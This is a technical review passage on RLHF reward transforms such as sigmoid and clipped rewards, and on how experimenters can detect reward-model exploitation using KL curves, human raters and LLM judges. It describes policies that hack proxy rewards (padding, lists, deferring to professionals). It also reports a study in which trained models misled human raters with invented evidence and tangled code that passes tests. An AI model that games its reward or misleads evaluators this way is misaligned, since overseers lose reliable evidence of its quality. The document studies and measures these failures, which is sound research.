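With sufficient samples, K1 or the Rao-Blackwellized estimator should be accurate enough to compare transforms. In the worked example, a 10% error in KL changes quality by about 0.04 at 40 nats, where the transform's benefit is 0.58. But at 4 nats, a 10% error changes quality by 0.03, nearly half of the 0.07 benefit.

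The penalty used in training presents a different problem, because an estimator with the right value can have the wrong gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four versions of the penalty in mathematics training, where a checker supplied the reward:

| Penalty | Gradient for the KL of whole responses | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1, subtracted from the reward | Correct | Stable |
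| K1, added to the loss | Averages zero | Unstable |
| K3, subtracted from the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3, added to the loss, as in GRPO | Biased | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but doesn't restrain the policy on average. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that K3 in the loss follows the gradient of the divergence measured in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one. The same β can therefore restrain policies differently in codebases that use different estimators.

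The estimator can change which models look best on a reward-KL plot. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each of two gradient estimators, varying β from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% were trained with the Rao-Blackwellized estimator. A test of a reward transform should therefore use the same form of KL penalty with and without the transform.

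Training two policies with the same KL penalty weight, β, does not ensure that they reach the same KL divergence. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues needed a weaker penalty to reach a given KL with the log-sigmoid reward than with raw scores, because the policy gained little more reward once the log-sigmoid saturated. At equal β, part of the log-sigmoid policy's advantage could have come from staying closer to the reference policy.

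### How much quality can a KL budget buy?

Recent theory sets a limit that no transform can raise. Aouad and colleagues consider a policy that chooses responses using M pairwise comparisons and stays within K nats of its reference policy. They prove that

gain in gold reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards and p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. The proof assumes that the gold rewards are independent and normally distributed.

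The limit depends on the smaller of the two terms. At 2 nats with plenty of data, it is 2σ. The policy that maximized the average score in the earlier example reached exactly this gain. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the data become the tighter limit at about 13 nats and limit the gain to 5.2σ. With 600 comparisons, this happens at about 7 nats, and the limit is 3.8σ. A transform uses the same comparisons as the raw score, so it can help the policy get closer to this limit but cannot raise it.

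A developer cannot use these numbers to decide when to stop reinforcement learning. The theorem describes the best possible result at a given KL divergence, while much of the divergence in real training produces less improvement than it could. The ceiling also does not predict a decline in quality, since it rises and then stays flat.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for bounded rewards: the gain in true reward can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact result for the best policy under a KL penalty:

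gain in the reward used for training = β × [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)].

The usual measure of drift includes only the first divergence. Two optimal policies can match on that measure and still have different gains, because β and the second divergence may differ. The two divergences can also differ greatly in size. For the best of 1,000 samples, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives upper bounds of 5.9 nats for the first and 992 nats for the second.

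Wahi also derives a bound on exploitation. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width W, the average gap between proxy and true reward can change by at most W√(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, the bound is a tenth of W. At 2 nats it equals W, the largest change possible, so it is uninformative for policies that have moved tens of nats.

### Plotting quality against the raw proxy score

Because KL has these faults, a second plot of average gold score against average raw proxy score is also useful. It shows how much quality improves with each point of proxy gain, which is closer to the definition of exploitation. Learning a harmless greeting would not move a policy on this plot unless the reward model gave it a higher score. Exploiting a heavy-tailed error would move the policy far along the proxy axis without raising its gold score.

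Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike on these axes than when plotted against KL. But reinforcement learning at first needed a larger proxy gain than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, though its gold score later peaked higher.

The two plots can support different conclusions. Suppose a transformed run has better quality at equal KL, but both runs lie on the same curve of gold score against raw proxy score. The two policies then have the same gold score at any given proxy score, so the transform has changed how far the policy moves to reach that proxy score, but not how much of the proxy gain is real. If the transformed run is higher on both plots, the case for reduced exploitation is much stronger.

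In theory, training on the raw score gives the highest average raw score available for a given KL divergence, so a transform should lower that average even if the reward model is perfect. A lower raw score at equal KL therefore doesn't show by itself that exploitation fell. The distribution of scores is more informative. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared policies with roughly equal KL and found that the log-sigmoid produced fewer very high and very low proxy scores. Fewer high scores could mean less exploitation or just less improvement on the easiest prompts, so a gold score or human judgments are needed to tell which.

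Both plots need several KL penalties and several random seeds for each reward, because a single penalty might suit one reward better and a single run might do well by chance. Amini and colleagues repeated the same training five times with the ordinary estimate of the KL gradient and found large differences in reward and divergence. Rafailov and colleagues used seven penalty strengths and also plotted intermediate checkpoints, which shows whether stopping a run early gives the same curve as using a stronger penalty.

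To estimate uncertainty, the experimenter should resample whole runs, since checkpoints from the same run are not independent. The comparison should also cover only divergences reached by runs under both rewards. If the transformed runs stop at 40 nats, the experimenter would have to train longer or weaken the KL penalty to find out whether quality holds up at 100.

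## How reliable are people and language-model judges as the test?

A quality-KL curve is reliable only if its measure of quality is reliable. A gold reward model can share the proxy's errors, so many experimenters instead ask people, or a language model not used in training, which of two responses is better. These judges' random mistakes average out over enough comparisons, but they may also consistently prefer long or confident responses. If a reward transform changes how often the policy writes such responses, that preference will change the judged win rate even if quality stays the same.

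### What makes a judgment held out

A judgment is held out if training had no chance to adapt to it. The prompts must be new to the policy, and the judge must not supply any of the reward. Ideally the judge doesn't choose the hyperparameters or the final checkpoint either, because picking the best of many runs also selects for that judge's errors. The judge should not know which policy wrote which response and should see each pair in both orders. The experimenter must compare several checkpoints against the same opponent, because a single win rate cannot show a decline.

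Fu and colleagues followed most of these rules. They removed prompts that appeared in both the training and test data and kept 256 prompts for testing. A language model compared the policy's response to each prompt with the starting policy's twice, switching their order the second time. A response earned 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie. The response with more points over the two rounds won the comparison, and equal totals gave each side half a win.

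Researchers have used human judgments to test for reward exploitation since the early days of RLHF. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained summarization policies against one reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, then asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

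The same study found that a measure can become less reliable as the policy changes. ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap, agreed with people on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from supervised models. On summaries from a policy trained with human feedback, it agreed on about 50%, no better than chance. A developer who has validated a judge on responses from the starting policy therefore needs to validate it again on responses from the trained policy.

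### A human check of one sigmoid-trained policy

Fu and colleagues checked one of their language-model judges, GPT-5-nano, against people. Two of the researchers independently labeled 200 comparisons involving a 2-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO on the centered sigmoid reward.

| Rater | Policy's win rate | Agreement with the other person | Agreement with GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 70.0% | 78.0% | 75.5% |
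| Annotator 2 | 71.5% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% | – | – |

Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because all three raters usually chose the policy. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two people agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.527, which implies a chance agreement of about 53%. Kappa between each person and GPT-5-nano was 0.451, so the judge agreed with each person almost as well as the two people agreed with each other. Agreement of 78% is respectable for this kind of task, since the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

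The close match in win rates is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5-nano and the first annotator disagreed on 49 of the 200 comparisons, but the disagreements happened to mostly cancel out. With that many disagreements, the 1.5-point difference between their win rates has a margin of error of up to 7 points, so the judge could be overrating the policy by about 5 points or underrating it by about 8.

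A larger problem is that the sample contains no responses from a policy trained on raw scores. The claim that the sigmoid reduces exploitation depends on comparing that policy with the sigmoid-trained one, and the annotators could not make that comparison. GPT-5-nano could score one policy's responses accurately and the other's too high.

The sample also pools comparisons from all the checkpoints, so it cannot show a late decline. For example, ten checkpoints with win rates of 55, 65, 75, 80, 85, 80, 75, 70, 60 and 55% would average 70%, the same as a policy that won 70% throughout. Finally, the annotators had a stake in the method, so blinding was important, but the paper's section on the human evaluation does not mention it.

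### How many comparisons does a test need?

For a win rate p measured on n independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a rate of 70% measured over 200 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is 6.4 percentage points. If those 200 comparisons were split equally among ten checkpoints, the margin at each would be 20 points.

Comparing two policies takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between win rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs about

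n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

comparisons. For 62% against 52%, the approximate final win rates with and without the sigmoid in one of Fu and colleagues' GRPO experiments, n is 380. With their 256 test prompts per policy, the chance of detecting a true difference of this size is about 63%.

Other designs need fewer comparisons. If both policies answer the same prompts, a paired analysis can remove the variation that comes from some prompts being easy or hard for both. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two policies' results, about 270 prompts would be enough. The policies can also be compared directly with each other. Under Bradley-Terry, a policy that beats the baseline 62% of the time should win about 60% of direct comparisons with one that beats it 52% of the time, and detecting that takes only about 190 comparisons in total. But a direct comparison can't show whether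 either policy is getting worse, so the fixed baseline is still necessary.

A late decline in win rate is especially hard to detect. Distinguishing 70% from 65% takes almost 1,400 comparisons at each of the two checkpoints. Choosing the best checkpoint after seeing the results can also create the appearance of a decline where there is none. If ten checkpoints all had a true win rate of 70%, and each had its own 200 comparisons, the highest measured rate would be about 75% on average. The final checkpoint would typically appear about 5 points worse than that.

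If a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 15% of pairs, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to a measured difference of 7, and detecting it takes roughly twice as many comparisons. All these figures cover only one pair of training runs, and labeling more responses from those runs does not account for variation between runs.

### Order, length and family

Language-model judges often choose a response because of its position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on pairs of summaries of similar length, drawn from 200 science articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured whichever summary was next to the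 article.

A judge that chose at random would reverse its verdict half the time when the two answers were swapped, so random error alone can't produce a higher rate. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports reversals on 55.4% of pairs across four open-weight judges and 78.8% for the worst judge. Repeating the question with the answers in the same order does not expose this position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a test of 21 judges in which two almost always repeated their verdicts yet strongly favoured one position.

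Showing each pair in both orders cancels the position bias but loses information, because a pair becomes a tie whenever the judge's preference changes with the order. If 55% of pairs become ties and the policy wins 80% of the rest, its measured win rate is 63.5%, counting each tie as half a win. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, disagreement between orders fell by 44% to 65% when the judge was allowed to call two responses equal and had to assess them criterion by criterion before deciding.

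Length matters more for testing reward transforms, because policies often learn to write longer responses. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons before Zarei and colleagues equalized the lengths, and 57% afterwards, when the lengths differed by only about one word on average. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article.

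Other studies disagree about how common length bias is. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other. Three of its five judges preferred the longer version, Claude preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A near-zero correlation on ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence that a judge won't favor a policy that has learned to pad its responses. Because judges differ, developers have to test the one they use.

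Adjusting for response length can change a conclusion. The adjustment lowered the preference rate for Stiennon and colleagues' policies by about 5 points, though people still preferred the best policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. In Fu and colleagues' benchmark results, a policy trained on the log-sigmoid wrote responses over 70% longer than the starting policy's. It won 53.8% of comparisons before the adjustment and 47.6% after it. The adjustment can also overcorrect by removing credit for useful detail, so it makes sense to report results from before and after it.

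Language-model judges also favour responses from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues had different judges rate the same responses, so that differences in quality between families would not be mistaken for bias. Each of four families received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from its own judge than from the others. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Judges assigned about twice the per-token probability to text from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

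In a test of reward transforms, much of this preference should cancel out, because both policies and the baseline usually come from the same model. A judge that prefers familiar text could still favour whichever policy stayed closer to that model. Using a judge from an unrelated model family is an easy precaution.

### Errors that unrelated judges share

Judges from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each question. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

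9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions; if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous questions, since the correct answer was whatever most people chose. But Kohli found a similar lack of independence when the judges compared pairs of responses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that language models' errors correlated with those of another kind of judge, called a decision model.

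Adding a third or fourth judge is therefore a poor defence against exploitation. A judge's usefulness depends on whether it shares the proxy reward model's errors, which a developer can measure with a set of human-labeled pairs. If the judge is wrong on 20% of all pairs but on 50% of those that the reward model gets wrong, it will miss much of the exploitation. The pairs should include responses from late in training, when the policy has had time to find the reward model's faults.

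### When people approve wrong answers

Human raters can share the reward model's errors too, since it learned from people like them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks with checkable answers. Some policies answered questions about long stories and argued for their choice, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers rated the answers, with three minutes for each question, and 10 students who knew Python rated the programs, with ten minutes for each. The raters did not know whether a response came from before or after reinforcement learning.

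| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the share of correct responses barely increased. The reading policies learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming policy wrote tangled code that could be wrong and still pass every test a rater tried. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. A win rate from these raters would have shown a clear improvement.

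Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticized this training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions could not be answered from what remained, so the policy could seldom learn to answer correctly. The reward model never saw the story, so it could not judge whether an answer was correct. As a result, training mostly rewarded arguments that sounded persuasive.

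Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both it and the policy model the full story, switched to a newer policy model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer policy model and the reasoning, but again cut the stories short for the policy and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

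The critics did not repeat the human study, and they examined the programming task only briefly. In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argue that the setup is realistic because many developers truncate long inputs and human raters rarely have time to check a long document.

The criticism makes the paper a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. It weakens the lesson for evaluation less, because blind raters still approved far more wrong answers after training. Hiding a response's source from raters cannot stop a persuasive argument from swaying them. The danger is greatest when the reward model can't check the answer, and neither of the proxies that Wang, Du and colleagues trained could verify facts.

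### Time, references and answer keys

Giving raters more time should help with factual tasks. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take an ordinary reader around 15 minutes, but the raters had about three. The dataset's answer key came from three to five people with no time limit.

Expertise helps less when there is no right answer. Awuni and colleagues had graduate-level researchers label 400 pairs of chatbot responses without knowing which models wrote them. The two researchers whose labels they kept agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.482. Instructions and regular feedback can make raters more consistent. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers both, and the labelers agreed with the research team 77% of the time.

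Tasks with checkable answers also show which language models are good judges. Norman and colleagues' 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and between 0.27 and 0.88 on JudgeBench, where the labels record which response is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a developer who chose it for its agreement with human preferences would have had one of the worst judges of correctness.

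With an answer key, the developer can also score the policy without any judge. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained a policy directly on correctness. Its answers improved, and it misled raters far less often when it was wrong.

A practical way to test a reward transform is to mix a few hundred checkable questions into the held-out prompts and report accuracy beside the win rate. If the win rate rises while accuracy falls, the judges are probably rewarding persuasion. Checking answers against a key won't reveal padding or an ingratiating tone, so the open-ended comparisons still need careful human raters. These raters should see responses from both the policy trained on raw scores and the policy trained on transformed scores.

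## Do sigmoid and clipped rewards reduce exploitation?

In experiments with PPO, a centered sigmoid reward prevented a collapse that occurred with raw scores. Clipping rewards to a moving window did not prevent it, and the sigmoid made much less difference under GRPO. Most of this evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who also found that the sigmoid hardly changed the quality of the best checkpoint. The policy may simply have moved more slowly toward the same faults, which would explain the results at least as well as reduced exploitation. Measured KL divergences could distinguish the two explanations, but the paper gives only the strength of the KL penalty.

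### PPO on a 2-billion-parameter model

For their main comparison, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on the preferred responses from about 33,000 preference pairs. They also trained a reward model of the same size, which identified the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. They then ran PPO with each reward for one epoch (one pass through the prompts) and saved ten checkpoints per run.

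The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest win rate on a separate set of test prompts.

| Reward | Win rate after one epoch | MT-Bench after one epoch | Win rate of best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 4.56 | – |
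| Raw scores | 0.1% | 1.93 | 70.5% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 | 69.9% |
| Clipping at running statistics | 0.0% | 1.26 | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 72.2% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 | 69.0% |
| Centered sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 | 69.4% |

By the end of the epoch, the policy trained on the raw score won only 0.37% of its comparisons before length adjustment, or three of 805 prompts. Its proxy score had kept rising while its judged win rate fell, which is clear exploitation, and the drop is too large to depend on the judge's finer preferences. Clipping and scaling by the running mean and standard deviation did no better.

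Changing the reward model instead gave mixed results. Averaging the weights of five reward models left the policy at 60.7%. The policy ended at 0% with a reward model that had a separate output for length, and also with one trained with a penalty on large scores.

Fu and colleagues then trained the three most successful methods for a second epoch. The win rate declined under min-max scaling and weight averaging, but not under the centered sigmoid.

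Two simpler changes also helped. When Fu and colleagues raised the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 in two-epoch runs, the proxy score fell and the win rate rose. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. Fu and colleagues present the ceiling result as direct evidence that a reward should be bounded. But the stronger penalty helped without any bound, so a bound may be only one of several ways to restrain the policy.

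### The best checkpoints were about equally good

The last column of the table best distinguishes less exploitation from slower movement. If the sigmoid had put the policy on a higher quality-KL curve, its best checkpoint should have beaten the best raw-score checkpoint, but it scored 69.4% against 70.5%. The best checkpoints for all six rewards scored within 3.3 points of each other, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Fu and colleagues list as a limitation that their method "does not improve peak performance".

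The comparison is fairly clean because it used one set of prompts to choose the checkpoints and another to score them. It is still noisy, since the sigmoid policy's final checkpoint scored 1.4 points higher on AlpacaEval than the checkpoint chosen as its best. The comparison could therefore have missed a small improvement in peak quality, but a large one is unlikely.

An earlier version of the paper also reports that win rates under raw scores, mean-and-standard-deviation scaling, clipping and the log-sigmoid all began to fall when the average raw proxy score reached about 6. The min-max and sigmoid policies never passed that score in one epoch. All the runs may therefore follow the same curve of quality against raw proxy score, with the min-max and sigmoid runs stopping earlier on it. These results don't suggest that a sigmoid-trained policy with an average score of 7 would write better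 responses than a raw-score policy with the same average.

Slower movement is still useful because a developer who trained on raw scores would have had to stop near the right checkpoint, and training for a few tenths of an epoch too long could have destroyed the model. Fu and colleagues claim only this benefit in the latest version of their paper. They say the sigmoid delays exploitation and widens the window for stopping early, but cannot prevent it if training continues long enough.

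### Why did clipping fail?

The clipped reward has an upper limit at every step, yet the clipped run ended no better than the raw one. Fu and colleagues don't explain why, but the most likely reason is that the limit rose with the running mean. If the running mean is 1 and the running standard deviation is 2, the limit is 3. If the mean then rises to 6 and the standard deviation stays at 2, the limit becomes 8, well above the level at which win rates began to fall. With a fixed limit of 5, the policy would have stopped gaining reward from higher scores long before that.

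Clipping does not change scores inside the window. Two responses there that score 5 and 6 are still one point apart after clipping, so the policy learns as much from the difference as it would from raw scores. Clipping shrinks or removes differences only when a response scores outside the window, and the window shifts to track where most scores fall.

The floor may also have done some harm. Fu and colleagues subtract 0.01 points for every token beyond 300 before applying the transform, so under clipping, a response already below the floor can grow longer without further penalty. The clipped policy's responses became more than three times as long as the starting policy's. But responses grew slightly longer still under mean-and-standard-deviation scaling, which has no floor, so the floor is unlikely to be the main cause of the growth.

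Freezing the window at its initial position would test the moving-ceiling explanation. If the frozen clip prevented the collapse, the movement was to blame.

A running clip limits any single response's reward to one standard deviation above the mean, so it largely prevents the heavy-tail failure that Kwa and colleagues described, in which a few absurdly overrated responses raise the average proxy score. The clip still failed on Gemma2-2B, which suggests that the collapse there came from a steady rise in ordinary scores. A bound can protect against heavy-tailed errors and still do little to stop such a rise.

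### How the sigmoid strengthens the KL penalty

Fu and colleagues' version of PPO includes the KL penalty in the reward. With a penalty weight of 0.005, moving one nat further from the reference policy subtracts 0.005 from the reward. On raw scores, the move increases the total reward if it raises the score by more than 0.005 points. A transform that shrinks score differences raises this threshold. If its slope is m, the score must rise by more than 0.005/m points.

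The next table gives the trade-off at several average leads over a typical reference response. It assumes a running standard deviation of 2, a running range of 20, and a log-sigmoid reference 2 points above a typical response. That reference is at about the 85th percentile if the reference scores have a standard deviation of 2.

| Reward | Lead of 0 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 6 | Win rate after one epoch |
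|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.1% |
| Clipping, inside the window | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 47.6% |
| Min-max scaling | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% |
| Centered sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 2.0 | 70.8% |

The three rewards with the lowest effective KL penalties all collapsed. Differences in this penalty would also explain why min-max scaling nearly matched the sigmoid while mean-and-standard-deviation scaling failed completely, even though both are linear at any given step and so neither gives diminishing returns. Dividing the reward by a range of 20 is equivalent to raising the KL penalty from 0.005 to 0.1, the stronger of the two settings that Fu and colleagues compared, while dividing by a standard deviation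 of 2 raises it only to 0.01, the weaker setting.

The second-epoch results also fit this explanation. Under min-max scaling, the gain in score needed for a given small increase in reward stays constant unless the range widens, so the policy can keep pursuing small gains. Under the sigmoid, the gain needed is a hundred times larger at a lead of 6 than at a lead of 0.

The paper doesn't report the actual range, so 20 is an assumption. The range between the running minimum and maximum can only grow, though, and the length penalty widens it further. A direct test would be to train on raw scores with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 and include those runs in the same comparison. If one of them matched the sigmoid at every KL divergence, a developer could get the same benefit by adjusting the KL penalty. The sigmoid might still be more convenient, because its effective KL penalty adjusts separately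 for each prompt and rises without tuning.

The shape of the transform matters even when the bounds stay the same. Fu and colleagues tried a sigmoid three times as steep as the ordinary one and shifted three points to the right, so that it stays near 0 until the policy is well ahead of the reference. Both sigmoids range from 0 to 1. With the steeper one, the policy improved slowly at first and later exploited the reward model. At a lead of 3 points, the steeper sigmoid has a slope of 0.75, compared with 0.045 for the ordinary one. A small further gain in score therefore raises the reward about 17 times as much, at a point where the reward model already estimates a 95% chance that people would prefer the response.

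That estimate is not reliable, since the predicted preference stopped tracking the judged win rate above about 0.8. The ordinary sigmoid's slope is still 64% of its maximum at 0.8 and 19% at 0.95, so the policy keeps earning some reward for gains that the reward model measures poorly. This is consistent with the sigmoid delaying exploitation without removing it.

### Is a steadier critic the cause?

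Fu and colleagues favour a different explanation, that very large rewards make PPO's critic hard to train. The critic learns, by minimizing squared error, to predict the reward that a partly written response will eventually earn, and PPO uses that prediction to compute each advantage. They argue that when this regression is hard, the advantages become erratic and the policy takes overly aggressive steps. In their plots, the critic's loss is much steadier with the sigmoid than with raw scores.

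Part of that difference arises because squared error grows with the square of the reward's scale. If raw scores have a standard deviation of 2 and sigmoid rewards have one of 0.2, a critic that predicts both equally well in relative terms will have a loss 100 times smaller with the sigmoid. A fairer measure would be the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts.

Large rewards cannot be the only cause of collapse, because the run that scaled rewards by the running mean and standard deviation also collapsed, even though its critic received rewards of moderate size. That critic might have struggled for another reason, since the running statistics keep changing the reward that a given response earns.

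The paper offers two theorems in support. The first limits the variance of the return, the total reward from a given token onward, to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is a discount on later rewards. Fu and colleagues list a γ of 1 among their PPO settings, which makes this limit infinite. Even without a discount, though, the sigmoid reward contributes a variance of at most 1/4, because it arrives only at the last token and lies between 0 and 1. This limits the absolute size of the critic's errors but doesn't make the reward easier to predict relative to its scale.

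The second theorem states that the sigmoid gives the least noisy gradient among unbiased rewards, meaning rewards whose average equals the sigmoid. For example, it compares a reward of 0.8 every time with a reward of 1 on 80% of occasions and 0 on the rest. The theorem shows that randomness in the reward adds noise, but it doesn't compare the sigmoid with raw scores, a fixed ceiling or any other deterministic shape.

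Fu and colleagues provide better evidence in a second set of experiments, which varied the training algorithm. They compared the sigmoid with raw scores on four base models, using Anthropic's helpfulness data. The sigmoid consistently helped under PPO and under Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), an older algorithm that also trains a critic. It helped less under GRPO, which has no critic.

### GRPO, model by model

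The average GRPO result hides large differences between models. On Gemma2-2B, the two rewards gave nearly the same results. On Gemma2-9B, the judged win rate fell slightly with both rewards late in training. On Qwen3-4B, the raw-score run ended slightly ahead.

Llama3.1-8B is the only clear case in the sigmoid's favour. The judged win rate fell from 68% to 52% with raw scores, but ended near 62% with the sigmoid. In both runs, though, the proxy score rose while the win rate fell. With the sigmoid, the exploitation either was milder at the end of the run or had started later.

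The final difference of 10 points has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 19 points, given 256 test prompts for each policy. That interval accounts only for the choice of prompts, not for differences between training runs or for this being the largest gap among four models. Several repeated training runs on Llama3.1-8B would be needed to show that the sigmoid reliably helps there.

In a previous version of the paper, Fu and colleagues tested GRPO only on Gemma2-2B. They reported no exploitation and attributed this to GRPO's lack of a critic. The Llama run corrects that conclusion by showing that a policy can exploit a reward model under GRPO too, so exploitation does not require an unstable critic.

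Fu and colleagues see the smaller effect under GRPO as support for the critic explanation, but it is weak support because GRPO differs from PPO in other relevant ways. GRPO's normalization restores most of the reward differences that the sigmoid shrinks, and its KL penalty sits outside the reward, so the penalty per nat of KL divergence stays about the same with or without the sigmoid. If the sigmoid helps in PPO by strengthening the KL penalty, that benefit should also largely disappear under GRPO.

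A2C doesn't separate the two explanations either, because like PPO it has a critic and subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. An algorithm that subtracts the penalty from the reward but has no critic and skips the division would separate them. The KL penalty would be the better explanation if the sigmoid helped as much there as in PPO, and the critic would be the better explanation if the sigmoid did nothing.

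The sigmoid also adds little protection against extreme scores in GRPO, because normalization already limits the advantages. Fu and colleagues used groups of five responses in their earlier GRPO runs, which caps each advantage at 2. The sigmoid can still change the relative sizes of the advantages within a group, which may explain the Llama result, but no experiment has isolated this effect.

### The log-sigmoid at equal KL divergence

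The log-sigmoid came before the centered sigmoid and did worse in Fu and colleagues' comparison, but the evidence for it is stronger. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues measured KL divergence and trained policies with a range of penalties, so their results don't depend on a single setting.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO for 20,000 steps per run, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The log-sigmoid had an advantage at every KL divergence under both evaluators, the T5-XXL reward model and a larger PaLM 2 model. The researchers prompted the larger model to choose between two responses, sampled eight choices with the responses in each order, and took the majority.

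The policies had moved equally far, so slower movement cannot explain that result. The cause may be less exploitation, or it may be that the log-sigmoid spreads improvement more evenly over prompts, which raises a win rate even if the reward model makes no errors. Wang and colleagues claim both benefits, citing the narrower spread of proxy scores in policies matched at about 18 nats for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness. The win rate rose more when they trained on both goals at once.

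The paper's counts of shortcuts are more direct evidence about exploitation. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores increasingly wrote their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores increasingly told users to consult a doctor, therapist or other professional. Both habits were much less common when the policies were trained with the log-sigmoid.

The list count is more convincing than the harmlessness count because earlier research had already identified lists as a shortcut. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues looked for common themes in the responses of a raw-score policy at about 14 nats, then counted words from the theme they found. This search could not reveal a habit that only the log-sigmoid policies developed. Repeating it on responses from a log-sigmoid policy would have made the comparison fair.

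They also tested the two parts of the transform separately. Subtracting a reference score from the raw score made no difference. Theory predicts this, because a shift that is the same for every response to a prompt doesn't change which policy is best. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than raw scores. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so without a reference the curve may flatten on one prompt before the policy has learned anything and never flatten on another.

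Fu and colleagues found much the same with the ordinary sigmoid. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten, while a sigmoid with no reference did much worse. The reference therefore proved essential in two studies with different models, data and curves, and providing one takes little compute.

The 47.6% in Fu and colleagues' table doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because the log-sigmoid's best checkpoint scored 72.2%, the highest of any method, before the policy deteriorated. The price table suggests a reason for the decline. With its higher reference, the log-sigmoid keeps the penalty for moving small relative to the reward gained until the policy is several points ahead, so under the same penalty the policy probably moved further than it did with the centered sigmoid. The log-sigmoid also has no lower limit, and a response 10 points below the reference receives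 about −10. If large rewards disturb the critic, large negative rewards like this would too.

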